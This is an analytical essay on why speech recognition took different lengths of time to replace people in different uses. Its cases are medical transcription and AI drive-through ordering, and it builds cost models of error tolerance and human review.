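*Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. The 2024 projection is as republished on the careers page *Medical Transcriptionists*.*

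The forecasters correctly predicted that transcriptionists would edit drafts produced by speech recognition software. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical Transcriptionists* now lists reviewing and editing these drafts among the job's main duties, and calls the software the most common equipment in the trade. But the forecasters wrongly assumed that the need for editors would keep the number of editors up. Someone correcting a draft gets through more notes than someone typing from scratch, and the bureau now gives this as a reason for the decline in jobs. Jobs also declined because hospitals sent transcription abroad and many doctors began typing their notes into electronic records.

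Since then the bureau has correctly projected that employment would fall, but the projected declines have probably been too small. It projected a 5% decline from 2023 to 2033, according to MyFuture, and nearly the same from 2024 to 2034. The second projection meant losing about 2,100 jobs in ten years, and the occupation lost about 1,900 in the first year. One year's change in a small occupation may partly reflect revisions to the data. But employment fell by an average of more than 5% a year from 2008 to 2025, and the latest projection is a fall of only 4% over the whole decade to 2035. At the earlier pace, about 24,500 jobs would remain in 2035, compared with the projected 40,200.

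Ambient scribes are a reason to expect the faster decline, because they remove the dictation that transcriptionists edit. But the remaining transcriptionists do the work that software has not yet taken over, and that work may shrink more slowly. If scribes replace transcriptionists, hospitals will lose the check that caught over 90% of the recogniser's clinically significant errors in 2016 and rely on the later check, which caught about half of the remaining errors.

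## Drive-through ordering, 2021 to 2026

A restaurant drive-through seems much easier for speech software than a doctor's surgery. The customer chooses from one menu, a wrong order usually costs a few dollars, and an employee wearing a headset can join the conversation at any moment. American fast-food chains began seriously testing automatic order-takers around 2021, and by late 2026 several had them in hundreds of restaurants, though most restaurants still did without them. Published figures for the share of orders that need staff help range from 3% to 60%, mainly because they measure different things.

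### From the speaker post to the kitchen

The system first has to pick out the customer's voice from the noise of the engine, wind, traffic, car radio and passengers. It also has to work out which speech is part of the order, since a child shouting "nuggets" from the back seat may or may not be ordering. At restaurants with two lanes, the microphone can pick up the next car's order. In one widely shared video, this apparently added nine sweet teas to a McDonald's customer's bill.

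AI ordering systems seem to have more trouble understanding customers than customers have hearing them. In Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study* (2025), mystery shoppers found the speaker clear on 98% of visits to restaurants with AI ordering, compared with 93% of all visits in the study. But they had to repeat part of their order on 34% of the AI visits, compared with 22% of all visits.

The system then has to match the words to the menu, which keeps changing. *Inside Wendy's drive-thru AI that makes ordering fast food even faster* (Kell, 2024) reports that the burger chain Wendy's needed software that would interpret "milkshake" as a Frosty, the chain's frozen dessert, and keep up with limited-time offers. Special requests are harder. If a burger has eight ingredients and a customer can ask for none, the usual amount or extra of each, there are 6,561 versions of that burger. One customer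 quoted in Intouch Insight's *Can a Voice AI Drive-Thru Become Your Best Order Taker?* asked for light ice in a soft drink. The system replied that the option was unavailable and dropped the drink from the order.

People also change their minds while ordering. Someone who says "a cheeseburger and a Coke, no, make that two" might want two Cokes or two of everything, and the "two" replaces the earlier number instead of adding to it. A system can transcribe that sentence perfectly and still get the order wrong. One shopper found five salads on an order that should have had one. In *Who's taking your fast-food order?* (Sataua, 2026), Alex Susskind, a Cornell University professor who studies restaurants, describes phoning a pizzeria to order one large pizza, half pepperoni and half plain. The AI assistant kept treating this as two pizzas however often he corrected it, and he had no easy way to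 reach a person, so he went to the restaurant. A drive-through system has to solve the same problem.

Finally, the software enters the order in the restaurant's till system, which sends it to screens in the kitchen. If nobody has marked an item as out of stock, the software will sell it anyway. The system at Bojangles, a chicken chain, lets employees enter shortages and the current waiting time. People then cook and pack the food, and they make mistakes too. The industry's usual measure, order accuracy, compares what the customer asked for with what was in the bag, so it combines the kitchen's errors with the software's.

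Errors accumulate over the steps of an order, as they do over the words of a sentence. If hearing the customer, matching the words to the menu, tracking changes and filling the bag each went right 97% of the time, and the failures were independent, about 89% of orders would be correct.

### McDonald's and IBM

McDonald's bought Apprente, a small voice-recognition company, in 2019. In June 2021 McDonald's chief executive, Chris Kempczinski, told an investors' conference that ten Chicago restaurants were using automatic ordering. He said it was about 85% accurate and that staff had to help with roughly one order in five. He expected the technology to reach drive-throughs within five years, but not in the next year or so, because 14,000 restaurants would vary far more in menus, promotions, dialects and weather than ten.

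IBM took over the technology later that year, and the trial grew to more than 100 American restaurants. In June 2022 Peter Saleh, an analyst at the investment firm BTIG, put its accuracy in the low 80% range, below the roughly 95% he expected McDonald's to want before a national rollout. If his figure and the previous year's are both right, accuracy had not improved in a year and may have slipped as the system served more customers.

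Kempczinski's 85% presumably described how well the software took orders. Intouch Insight also found that 85% of orders were right across the chains it visited in 2021, but it checked the bag, so the matching figures probably don't show that the software did as well as human staff. If the software got 15% of orders wrong and the kitchen then made its own mistakes, fewer than 85% of orders would be right on Intouch's measure.

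McDonald's ended the trial in the summer of 2024. It told franchisees that the trial had had successes, but that it wanted to explore voice ordering more broadly and still expected the technology to be part of its restaurants' future. It did not blame accuracy or publish a final figure for it. Press reports cited unnamed people who said the system had trouble with accents and dialects, and customers had been posting videos of absurd orders for more than a year. The company's explanation suggests a change of supplier, which fits a report by Fortune (2026) that McDonald's now works with Google on AI systems.

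### Expansion after the doubts

Taco Bell began a wide rollout in 2024. By August 2025 the system was in more than 500 restaurants and had taken about two million orders, but the company's technology chief, Dane Mathews, told the *Wall Street Journal* that month that it was reconsidering where to use it. Mathews said the system sometimes let him down, and thought a person might do better at a busy restaurant with a long queue. Customers had also been making fun of it, and one asked for 18,000 cups of water, apparently to reach a human. Restaurant Dive (2026) summarised the company's difficulty as inconsistent performance.

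Taco Bell continued the rollout anyway. In July 2026, Revell (2026) reported in *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* that the chain was extending its partnership with the supplier, Omilia, and that the system was in more than 890 restaurants across 38 states. That is about 12% of Taco Bell's roughly 7,600 American restaurants. A forecaster would have expected a much larger share based on the launch in 2024, and would probably have expected a retreat based on the headlines of August 2025.

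Nearly all of the many other published figures come from a chain or its supplier. PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Says AI Helps Workers Live Más, Quit Less* (2026) reports that Omilia saw early signs of lower staff turnover at Taco Bell's AI restaurants, with sales level or better. This could be true, since taking orders over a headset during the dinner rush is hard. But without knowing how Taco Bell chose the restaurants, nobody can tell how much of the difference the software caused.

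Checkers and Rally's, two burger brands under one owner, use AI for about 1.1 million drive-through orders a month, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026). The company reports that orders needing an employee have fallen by half since January 2026, and plans to have the system in more than 360 drive-throughs by the end of March 2027. The volume is believable, since it would come to about 100 orders a day at each of 360 restaurants. The halving is hard to interpret without a starting point, because a fall from 30% to 15% of orders would free much more staff time than a fall from 4% to 2%.

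Outsiders also can't always tell who is helping the software. Presto Automation, which sold order-taking software to Checkers and other chains, disclosed in late 2023 that workers in countries such as the Philippines assisted with more than 70% of its orders. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto had misled investors about how much human help the product needed. The case resembles the 2009 dispute over SpinVox's voicemail transcribers. Customers and mystery shoppers would hear only the machine. Nothing suggests that Checkers' current figures leave out help from remote workers, but a claim about "crew" handovers would not cover such help.

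McDonald's is preparing a second attempt at automating drive-through orders. PYMNTS's *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026) describes ArchIQ, a system that takes orders, tracks stock and checks bags by weight before they leave the window. The American rollout is due to begin in 2027. McDonald's says its voice agent, Archy, is more than 90% accurate and expects it to free at least 50 hours of labour per restaurant each week. PYMNTS notes that both figures are self-reported and unaudited. A restaurant open 18 hours a day is open 126 hours a week, so 50 hours is about 40% of the time needed to keep one person at the speaker. Even on its own estimate, McDonald's does not seem to expect the order-taker's job to disappear.

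The five-year period in Kempczinski's forecast ended in June 2026. By then AI was taking orders at hundreds of drive-throughs run by competitors, while McDonald's was still testing its own system.

### What the mystery shoppers found

Intouch Insight is a Canadian company that sells mystery shopping to restaurant chains. It benefits when chains want more tests but has no obvious stake in whether AI ordering does well or badly, so its studies are the best outside evidence. It has run three studies with the same basic design, making 40 visits to each of three chains.

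| Visits made in | AI took the whole order | AI took part of it, then staff | Orders right at AI sites | Orders right in the comparison study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 89 of 120 (74%) | 26 (22%) | 83% | 89% |
| June–July 2025 | 72% of 120 | 21% | 82.5% | 87% |
| June–July 2026 | 77 of 120 (64%) | 15 (13%) | 90.8% | 89.3% |

*Figures from Intouch Insight. The comparison studies cover all the chains it visited, ten in 2024 and thirteen in 2025 and 2026.*

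The January 2025 results come from Intouch Insight's *Emerging Experiences* (2025), which covered Bojangles, Taco Bell and Wendy's. Shoppers had to order a main item, a side and a drink, and change something about the order. Special requests caused 65% of the wrong orders. Of the shoppers who were passed to an employee, 42% blamed a glitch in the AI.

The summer 2025 study also reported accuracy by who took the order. When the AI handled everything, 81% of orders were right. When the AI started and an employee finished, 95% were right, though that figure rests on only about 25 orders. Employees did better even though they were getting the harder orders, since they most often stepped in because of a special request, a question or an unavailable item. The AI took 72% of orders by itself and got 81% of those right, so it succeeded alone on about 58% of all visits.

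#### How much better the 2026 results are

Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* reported that accuracy at AI sites rose from 82.5% to 90.8%, equivalent to 99 and 109 correct orders out of 120. If accuracy had not changed, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in seventeen, so the improvement is probable but not certain.

The 90.8% is also the accuracy of the restaurants, not of the software. Shoppers went to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's restaurants that were reported to be using AI, but on 28 of the 120 visits staff took the whole order. Perhaps managers had switched the AI off, or the reports were wrong. The count of 109 correct orders evidently includes those visits. Even if staff got all 28 right, 81 of the other 92 orders were right, or 88%, so there was still an improvement.

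The AI finished the order alone on 64% of all 120 visits, down from 72% in 2025. Among visits where it took at least part of the order, the share it finished alone rose from about 77% to 84%. This second share is better for judging the software, while the share of all visits is better for judging how much work the restaurant avoided.

If the 77 orders that the AI completed in 2026 were as accurate as the rest, about 70 of them were right. That is 58% of all visits, the same as the year before, or 76% of the visits in which the AI took part, up from about 63%. The software probably improved a fair amount, but a customer at one of these restaurants was no more likely than before to have the AI take the whole order correctly.

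Other measures improved less. Nearly three in ten shoppers still had to repeat something, and 21.7% found the AI difficult to deal with. One paid for an extra side because the system added the default fries to a combo meal when the customer wanted chili.

AI sites no longer had a speed advantage, averaging 5 minutes 14 seconds in the lane compared with 5 minutes 15 seconds at the same three brands in the main study. Earlier studies had reported faster service at AI sites, but they compared those sites with an average over all chains. In January 2025, Taco Bell's AI sites took 5 minutes 15 seconds, which was faster than the all-chain average of 5 minutes 29 seconds but slower than Taco Bell's own average of 4 minutes 15 seconds in the 2024 study. The AI sites had more cars waiting and the visits were at different times of year, so this doesn't prove that the AI slowed service, but it gives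 no support to the claim that the AI sped it up.

The clearest gain for a restaurant is in upselling. The AI sites offered customers something extra on 79.2% of visits, 20 points more than the same brands did in the main study. Employees forget to ask, or don't like to. A restaurant chain could profit from a machine that always makes the offer, even if the machine is no faster or more accurate than the chain's employees.

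#### Three per cent and forty per cent

The 22% intervention rate in January 2025 was an average of very different chains.

| Chain | Staff stepped in | Orders right | Shoppers who found the AI "easy and smooth" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bojangles | 3% | 78% | 67% |
| Taco Bell | 30% | 93% | 57% |
| Wendy's | 33% | 80% | 23% |

*Figures from Intouch Insight, 40 visits per chain.*

The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion* uses these intervention rates to argue that the more mature systems are pulling ahead, and gives much of its space to Hi Auto, Bojangles' supplier. It omits the accuracy results, in which Bojangles came last. A system that almost never calls an employee may be very capable, or it may be bad at detecting its own mistakes. At Bojangles, more than one order in five was wrong but staff intervened in only one of 40 visits, so undetected mistakes must be at least part of the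 explanation. Staff intervened ten times as often at Taco Bell, where orders were the most accurate. Wendy's had both a high intervention rate and low accuracy. Each chain had only 40 visits, so some of the difference in accuracy could be due to chance.

The 40% figure is harder to explain. PYMNTS, citing QSR Magazine's 2026 drive-through report, reports that 40% of AI interactions at Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's finished without an employee, double the share the year before. Intouch's 2026 study covered the same three chains, and QSR Magazine was Intouch's partner in the January 2025 study, so the 40% figure and Intouch's figure probably describe the same visits. But by Intouch's count, 84% of the interactions, or 64% of all visits, finished without an employee. Doubling to 40% also implies a share of 20% the year before, when Intouch found 72%.

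QSR Magazine may have used a much stricter definition, such as counting only orders in which no employee spoke before the pickup window and the customer repeated nothing. Someone may also have confused two columns, because 21% was the share of orders that the AI handed over in 2025. Intouch's 77 of 92 is the safer number, since Intouch reports both what it counted and the total.

An earlier result from the same company is a reason for caution about all of these percentages. Intouch Insight (2024) reported 95% accuracy on visits where shoppers believed they had dealt with an AI. In January 2025, accuracy was 83% at sites with confirmed AI ordering. The software had probably not got worse. Shoppers in the 2024 study had to guess whether they were talking to a machine, so a smooth order taken by a person after a recorded greeting could easily have been counted as an AI order.

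### People get orders wrong too

People took nearly all the orders in the 2026 study, and 89.3% of orders across its 13 chains were right. In the previous eight years, accuracy ranged from 84% to 89%. Accuracy varies more between chains than between years, with six-year averages from 92% at Chick-fil-A to 81% at KFC (Fortune, 2025). Special requests are also the main source of errors when people take orders, accounting for 43% of wrong orders in 2026.

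This is a much lower standard than the ones in medicine or banking, so an AI order-taker that is about 90% accurate roughly matches the people it would replace. McDonald's claim of "above 90%" for Archy would be about average if it refers to the food customers receive, and worse than it sounds if it refers only to the order that reaches the kitchen. Customers may not mind much. According to Daily Voice's *Intouch Insight Releases Annual Drive-Thru Study For 2026* (2026), 38.4% of shoppers cared most about speed and 28.4% about accuracy. In the summer of 2025, 97% were satisfied with AI sites, although those sites got more orders wrong than average. Intouch thought novelty might explain some of that satisfaction, and in 2026 the figure was 94.2%, almost the same as for all chains.

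Few restaurants have adopted the technology so far. According to a National Restaurant Association report released in February 2026 and summarised by Restaurant Dive, 26% of restaurant operators used an AI tool, mostly for marketing, and 6% of restaurants used AI to take customers' orders. Many of the other 94% have no drive-through, so the share is probably higher among restaurants that do. The adoption date for drive-through ordering is still open, because that share would have to be several times higher to pass half, and Taco Bell, one of the most committed large chains, was at about 12% in July.

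Some chains may never adopt AI order-taking. Chick-fil-A's chief executive, Andrew Cathy, told CNBC in October 2026 that the company would use AI behind the scenes but would not replace its order-takers, because "that hospitality is so important to create that warm environment". Its employees often walk along the line of cars with tablets. Chick-fil-A had the slowest drive-through of the 13 chains in 2026, at 7 minutes 6 seconds, but 98% of its customers were satisfied. Susskind, the Cornell professor, thinks the conversation with employees makes the wait easier to bear. Cathy did not give errors as the reason for his decision, so better recognition would not change it.

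## Why the delays differed from case to case

AT&T's recogniser handled calls without supervision from the day it entered service, while people who dictate letters still have to correct them 29 years after continuous dictation went on sale. The table compares these uses with the others. An asterisk marks a date based on judgement, and a dash means there is no clear date.

| Use | Early forecast | Benchmark reached | On sale or in service | Unsupervised use | Adoption | Years from sale to unsupervised use |
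|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator-assisted calls | 1992, for 1994 | 1990 | 1992 | 1992 | 1994* | 0 |
| Dictation on a PC | 1997, for 2007 | 2015* | 1997 | Open | Open | 29 so far |
| Spoken commands at home | 1997, for 2007 | – | 2015 | 2015* | Open | 0 |
| Transcripts of conversation | 1997, for 2020 | 2016* | 2009 | 2009* for online video; open for court records | Open | 0, or 17 so far |
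| Notes from a consultation | – | – | 2020* | Open | Open | 6 so far |
| Drive-through orders | 2021, for 2026 | – | 2021 | 2026* | Open | 5 |

Product launches are the firmest dates here, but even they depend on which product is chosen. Dragon's first program for PCs came out in 1989, cost $10,000 and could transcribe 12 words a minute, according to Speech Technology's *Despite Great Progress, Engine and Interface Challenges Remain*. Measuring from that program's launch would add eight years to the dictation gap.

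The other dates involve more interpretation. Microsoft claimed human parity in 2016, but Saon and colleagues at IBM reached a lower error rate the next year and said it still fell short of human accuracy. The 2026 date for drive-throughs is the most doubtful in the table. That year, restaurants with AI ordering got orders right about as often as other restaurants, but staff had to finish roughly one in six of the orders the AI started.

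These cases had no standard delay that a forecaster could have learned. Speech recognition began handling operator calls two years after the benchmark result, while captions for online video arrived seven years before the parity claim. Dictation software went on sale 18 years before a recogniser may have matched people on read sentences, and users still check the text. Differences in how serious a mistake would be explain more of the pattern than the test scores do.

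### How many failures a use can bear

Suppose that a correct result saves a company *v*, and that an error nobody catches costs it *L*. If the system fails on a share *p* of its tasks, the average gain per task is (1 − *p*) × *v* − *p* × *L*. This is positive only when

*p* < *v* / (*v* + *L*)

The error tolerance is the highest failure rate at which unsupervised use still saves money. If a correct result saves $0.50 and an uncaught error costs $5, a company can accept failures on about 9% of tasks. If the error costs $500, it can accept about 0.1%. The same software could therefore save money in a restaurant but lose money in a pharmacy, where errors can cost far more.

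This version compares the machine with a person who never makes mistakes. If people fail on a share *b* of the same tasks, at the same cost per error, replacing them also removes their errors, and the tolerance rises to (*v* + *bL*) / (*v* + *L*). In 2026, people took nearly all orders at American drive-throughs, and about 10.7% of orders were wrong. If an error costs $5, using that rate for *b* raises the tolerance from 9% to about 19%. If an error costs $500 and people fail 1% of the time, the tolerance is about 1.1%. So when errors are expensive, the machine has to be almost as reliable as the person, and the wages it saves hardly affect the tolerance.

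The size of *L* depends partly on how long an error stays hidden. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) includes more than checking time in the cost of verification, because the company is liable for as long as the error goes undetected. A customer who gets five salads finds out at the window, but a false allergy in a medical record can mislead doctors for years.

### When a person checks every result

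Most of the products that people could not trust alone went into use with a person checking them. Let each check cost *c*, and let the reviewer miss a share *m* of the errors. A caught error does no damage but saves nothing, because somebody has to do the task again. The average gain is then (1 − *p*) × *v* − *c* − *p* × *m* × *L*, and checked use pays when

*p* < (*v* − *c*) / (*v* + *mL*)

If a check costs $0.10 and misses one error in ten, checking raises the highest acceptable failure rate from 9% to 40% when an error costs $5, and from 0.1% to 0.8% when an error costs $500. If checking costs as much as doing the task, no failure rate is low enough. A fast typist using a dictation program in 1999 was in roughly this position.

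A company also has to decide whether to check. Checking is worthwhile when the damage it prevents, (1 − *m*) × *p* × *L*, is greater than its cost, *c*.

| Cost of an uncaught error | Best to use unchecked | Best to check every result | Best to leave to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Below 2.2% failures | 2.2% to 40% | Above 40% |
| $500 | Below 0.02% | 0.02% to 0.8% | Above 0.8% |

*Most profitable arrangement when a correct result saves $0.50, a check costs $0.10 and the reviewer misses one error in ten.*

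If each error costs $5, unsupervised use becomes profitable once the failure rate falls to 9%, but having people check the output is more profitable until the rate falls to 2.2%. A sensible company would therefore keep its reviewers until then. A forecaster who calculates only the first threshold will predict their removal too early.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Review is worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds *c* / *L* plus the error rate that remains after review. No single confidence threshold therefore suits every field on a form, because a wrong payment amount does more harm than a misspelled street. Lonkar's argument is theoretical and includes no measurements. The idea is older than current AI. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative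 User Interfaces*, used it for a Microsoft program that read incoming email and guessed whether the user wanted to schedule a meeting. The program opened the calendar when the probability was high, asked the user when it was middling, and did nothing when it was low.

#### Reviewers get worse as machines get better

The miss rate *m* is unlikely to stay constant. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets, so verifying very accurate output can cost more than verifying mediocre output. Suppose a system's failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its reviewers go from missing one error in ten to missing half. The errors that get through fall only by half, from 0.1% to 0.05% of tasks, despite the tenfold improvement in the system. *Flow-by-Flow* also cites Bastani and Cachon, who found that supervisors must be paid more to stay vigilant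 as the AI becomes more accurate.

A company can avoid some of this by checking only the doubtful results, but then the software has to identify them. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested this on six document tasks from financial services, using four AI models with three setups for each. Of the 72 combinations, 57 could produce a perfect result in a single demonstration, but only 32 met a stricter standard that covered accuracy over every run, consistency, real citations and a useful confidence score.

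When the model gave no confidence score, a reviewer had to check everything. When it had to cite its sources and state its confidence, reviewers could skip about half the output, and the errors they missed by doing so stayed within 1% of all results in 17 of 20 set-ups. Having the model check its own work cut the share to review from 49% to 44%, but it took 2.3 times as long as the plain version and stayed within the 1% limit in only 16 of 20 set-ups.

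Ahuja's sample was small and most of the documents were artificial, so these percentages may not carry over to real offices. One result bears directly on medical notes, because a consultation note is also a summary. When the models summarised real financial filings, their stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right claims from wrong ones. Confidence was much easier to estimate for AT&T's recogniser, which only had to score how well a sound matched one of five words.

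*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proves that loosening a check never reduces the number of answers released but can raise or lower the error rate among them. A company therefore cannot work out the right setting from the automation rate alone, and even a good check needs testing in use.

### One progress curve, many deployment dates

If failures halve every *h* years, the time they take to fall from *p* to a tolerance of *p*\* is

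years = *h* × log₂(*p* / *p*\*)

The tolerances for the $5 and $500 errors, 9.1% and 0.1%, are about 6.5 halvings apart. The halving time, *h*, varied across speech recognition tests. Errors on the naval queries of the late 1980s fell by a third a year, or a halving every 1.7 years. *Challenges in Adopting Speech Recognition* (Deng and Huang, 2004) reports an average fall of about 10% a year across all DARPA's tests from 1988 to 2003, or a halving every 6.6 years. The $500 use would follow the $5 use after 11 years at the faster pace and after 43 years at the slower one.

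| Cost of an uncaught error | Highest tolerable failure rate | Halvings needed from 20% | Years if failures halve every 1.7 years | Years if they halve every 6.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 50% | None | 0 | 0 |
| $5 | 9.1% | 1.1 | 2 | 7 |
| $50 | 1% | 4.3 | 7 | 29 |
| $500 | 0.1% | 7.6 | 13 | 50 |

*When unsupervised use starts to pay for a system that now fails on 20% of tasks, if a correct result saves $0.50.*

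Even a system that improves at a steady pace therefore has no single date when it starts to work. For decades, people who watch the 50-cent uses can rightly call the technology mature while those who watch the $500 uses rightly call it a disappointment. Both columns of years in the table assume that the failure rate for whole tasks halves as quickly as the word error rate. This is too optimistic for long texts, where most errors must be eliminated before any text comes out clean.

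The later halvings may also cost more. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, modelled this for computer vision and concluded that good accuracy can be cheap while near-perfect accuracy is disproportionately expensive. A company may do best to automate only part of the work and permanently keep people for the rest. They estimate that a firm developing its own system can profitably automate tasks that account for only about 11% of the pay for work that computer vision could affect. The share rises a lot when one supplier spreads the cost over many customers. Some uses may never run unsupervised, because nobody has a reason to pay for the extra accuracy.

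### The curve did not hold still

Errors did not halve at anything close to a constant rate on the best-documented benchmark in the field. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) lists the leading results on telephone conversations over twenty years. Those results, together with Microsoft's 2017 result, show progress at three very different speeds.

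| Period | Error rate at start and end | Average fall per year | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 43% to 19.3% | 15% | 4.3 |
| 2000–2004 | 19.3% to 15.2% | 6% | 11.6 |
| 2015–2017 | 8.0% to 5.1% | 20% | 3.1 |

*The 2004 evaluation used different recordings, so its figure is only roughly comparable.*

In 2004, a forecaster extrapolating from the previous four years would have expected the error rate to reach 5.1% in about 2022. Extrapolating from the late 1990s would have given about 2011. The rate reached 5.1% in 2017, near the middle, but only because a sudden drop roughly offset a long period of slow improvement.

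DARPA's target was less accurate than a straight-line extrapolation of past progress would have been. In 2002 the agency began a programme that, according to Deng and Huang, aimed to cut errors on telephone conversations by more than 25% a year for five years, from 30–40% to 5–10%. The yearly and five-year goals were consistent, since five annual cuts of 25% would take a 35% error rate to about 8%. IBM reported an error rate of 8.0% in 2015, about eight years after the target date.

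By 2010 many people had stopped expecting speech recognition to succeed. In May of that year the writer Robert Fortner declared it dead in his essay *Rest in Peas*. He wrote that accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001" at about 80%, that more data and computing power no longer helped, and that the approach of the previous two decades had reached a dead end. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn't Dead* called his analysis thorough but rejected his conclusion.

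Fortner had good evidence for a plateau. The standard tests had stopped, DARPA had moved its money, and Microsoft's researchers had no project that aimed at human-level recognition. Fortner somewhat overstated the plateau, because IBM's 2004 error rate was about a fifth lower than the best of 2000. But a forecaster who trusted the essay would have ruled out every use that needed much better recognition, about a year before the neural networks arrived. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, cut the error rate on one set of calls from 27.4% to 18.5%, which would have taken nearly four years at the old rate of 10% a year.

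The forecasts were no better after the jump. The 2015 IBM paper extrapolated from the historical trend and predicted human accuracy "within the next decade". The following year, Microsoft announced that it had reached human accuracy. The forecast was wrong partly because IBM had assumed a human error rate of 4%, while Microsoft measured 5.9%, which was easier to match.

A plateau in accuracy delays every use that the technology is not yet accurate enough for, and a jump brings several of them forward together. The halving formula still gives the order in which uses should become worthwhile, because the order depends only on how much error each use can tolerate, but it predicts the years poorly.

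### Causes that better recognition would not have removed

The value *v* is the saving over the next best way of doing the job, which may not be a person. CIO Insight's *Weak Speech Recognition Leaves Customers Cold* cites an estimate by the research firm Forrester that an automated call cost 20 cents a minute and live help $7. The $7 was more likely the cost of a whole call, since $7 a minute comes to $420 an hour. Either way, automated calls saved a lot compared with an employee but almost nothing compared with a website, and the article reports that the web proved better at complex requests such as travel bookings. It puts the speech recognition market at $140 million in 2000 and $117 million in 2004, even though recognisers improved over those years.

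Deng and Huang wrongly predicted in January 2004 that the rise of web applications would not reduce telephone contact with companies. A few months earlier, Southwest Airlines had announced the closure of three reservation centres. Both men worked on speech at Microsoft and may have paid more attention to recognisers than to airlines.

Customers' preferences limit how many people want a use of speech recognition, without changing how many errors that use can tolerate. Shoppers like to see ten prices at once, and iPhone owners disliked talking to Siri in public. A chain such as Chick-fil-A can also decide that a human order-taker is part of what it sells.

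Integration with other systems is the least visible cause. In 1994 the makers of WordPerfect, then a leading word processor, agreed to include DragonDictate in the box, according to Speech Technology. Buyers had to send away for a microphone, and the marketing material did not mention dictation. The bundling made no difference to sales of either product.

AT&T needed most of a century to replace its operators with mechanical switches, a technology that dated from the 1880s. The economic historians James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that the manual switchboard was so entangled with the rest of the business that AT&T had to adapt both the company and the equipment before automation paid. The speech recogniser of 1992 avoided these changes because engineers could install it in an ordinary operator's position. This probably contributed as much to its two-year rollout as its accuracy did.

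Liability works mostly by raising *L*, but it also determines who pays. If a restaurant's software makes a mistake, the restaurant refunds a few dollars. If a scribe records an examination that never happened, the doctor who signed the note is liable, while the supplier has already collected its fee. The doctor therefore has a reason to keep checking notes even at failure rates that the hospital as a whole might accept.

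#### Which cause did most

The keyboard caused most of the delay in desktop dictation, because fast typists have little reason to give it up. In the 1990s, though, poor reliability was the bigger obstacle, and even slow typists had trouble with dictation. In flight booking, the alternative to speech caused nearly all of the delay, because the spoken lines worked well enough to sell tickets.

For medical notes, the main cause of delay was unreliable results, especially errors that a reader can't spot, and the second was liability. Doctors had already been slow to adopt ordinary dictation software. *Speech impediment* (Chin, 2004) reported that the market was growing, but more slowly than its promoters had expected.

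Drive-through ordering also suffered mainly from unreliable results, mostly when customers made special requests or changed their minds. The second obstacle was that menus and promotions differ between thousands of restaurants. Customer preferences seem to have mattered little, because most shoppers were satisfied with AI ordering. Home speakers recognized speech well enough for timers and music, but adoption stalled because people found few other uses for them.

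Across all the cases, unreliable results and the effort of finding them probably delayed speech recognition more than anything else. Good alternatives came second, followed by liability, preferences and integration. Integration's rank is the least certain and may deserve to be higher, because companies publish accuracy figures but seldom report integration failures, such as a till system that would not accept an order.

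### Is "reliability" only a label?

A sceptic could object that this explains nothing, because anyone who can choose *v* and *L* after seeing whether a product spread can make the formula fit. They can call the failure rate tolerable if the product spread and too high if it didn't.

The objection is reasonable, and drive-throughs show how easily the formula can be fitted to an outcome. With a saving of $0.50 per order, a cost of $5 per wrong order and staff who get 10.7% of orders wrong, the tolerance is 19%. AI sites got 17.5% of orders wrong in summer 2025 and Taco Bell kept expanding its use of AI, so the formula seems to fit. If a wrong order costs $10 instead, because some customers don't come back, the tolerance falls to 15% and the same expansion looks like a mistake. No chain has published what a wrong order costs it.

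Several people named reliability as the obstacle before the outcome was known, which makes their views a fairer test of that explanation. Deng and Huang wrote in 2004 that recognition error rates "override all other issues" in the adoption of speech recognition. They added that correcting errors was cumbersome enough to put users off, especially when the software repeated a mistake they had just fixed. They expected most of the design constraints on speech products to disappear once errors fell far enough.

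Later events only partly support Deng and Huang. Hannun notes that most people rarely used speech recognition before 2010. In the 2010s, errors fell sharply and voice assistants spread. But office workers kept typing, even though they had far better recognisers than any Deng and Huang could have bought.

Forecasts that include a number are rarer. In 2022, the investment analyst Peter Saleh estimated that McDonald's needed about 95% accuracy. McDonald's ended its trial two years later, which is consistent with his estimate, though the company never blamed accuracy. Taco Bell then expanded without showing that it had reached 95%. Saleh may therefore have been right about McDonald's, but 95% was not an industry-wide standard.

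Poor reliability is therefore a real explanation for delays, at least where people were still doing the job by hand and no better alternative had appeared. But it is little help in predicting them unless someone states in advance what an error costs and what failure rate is tolerable. Companies could work out both from their figures on wages, refunds and complaints, but almost none publish the result.

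### What the early successes shared

The uses that worked early had narrow tasks, errors with minor consequences, and a person who could take over when the system failed. AT&T's operator service, NTT's banking line and the stockbrokers' quotation lines had all three. Even in the middle of the plateau, Fortner conceded that saying "one" into a telephone worked about as well as pressing the button.

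A narrow task lowers the failure rate *p*, and a cheap error lowers *L*. A person on hand helps because the machine can pass them a failure before it does damage. Suppose a system fails on 5% of tasks and a correct result saves $0.50. If nobody catches the failures, the system saves money only where an error costs less than $9.50. If it detects nine failures in ten and passes them to an employee, it saves money where an error costs up to $95, even though its recognition is no better.

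The person doesn't have to be an employee. Someone who asks a kitchen speaker for a ten-minute timer hears "two minutes" and corrects it.

A narrow task was not enough by itself. Harpy had a very narrow task and met its target in 1976, but computing cost about five dollars per sentence, which made its *v* negative, and it never became a product. In drive-through ordering, errors did little harm and an employee was on a headset from the start. The task looked narrow because the menu fits on a board, but special requests made it much broader than the menu.

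## What the record suggests about frontier AI models

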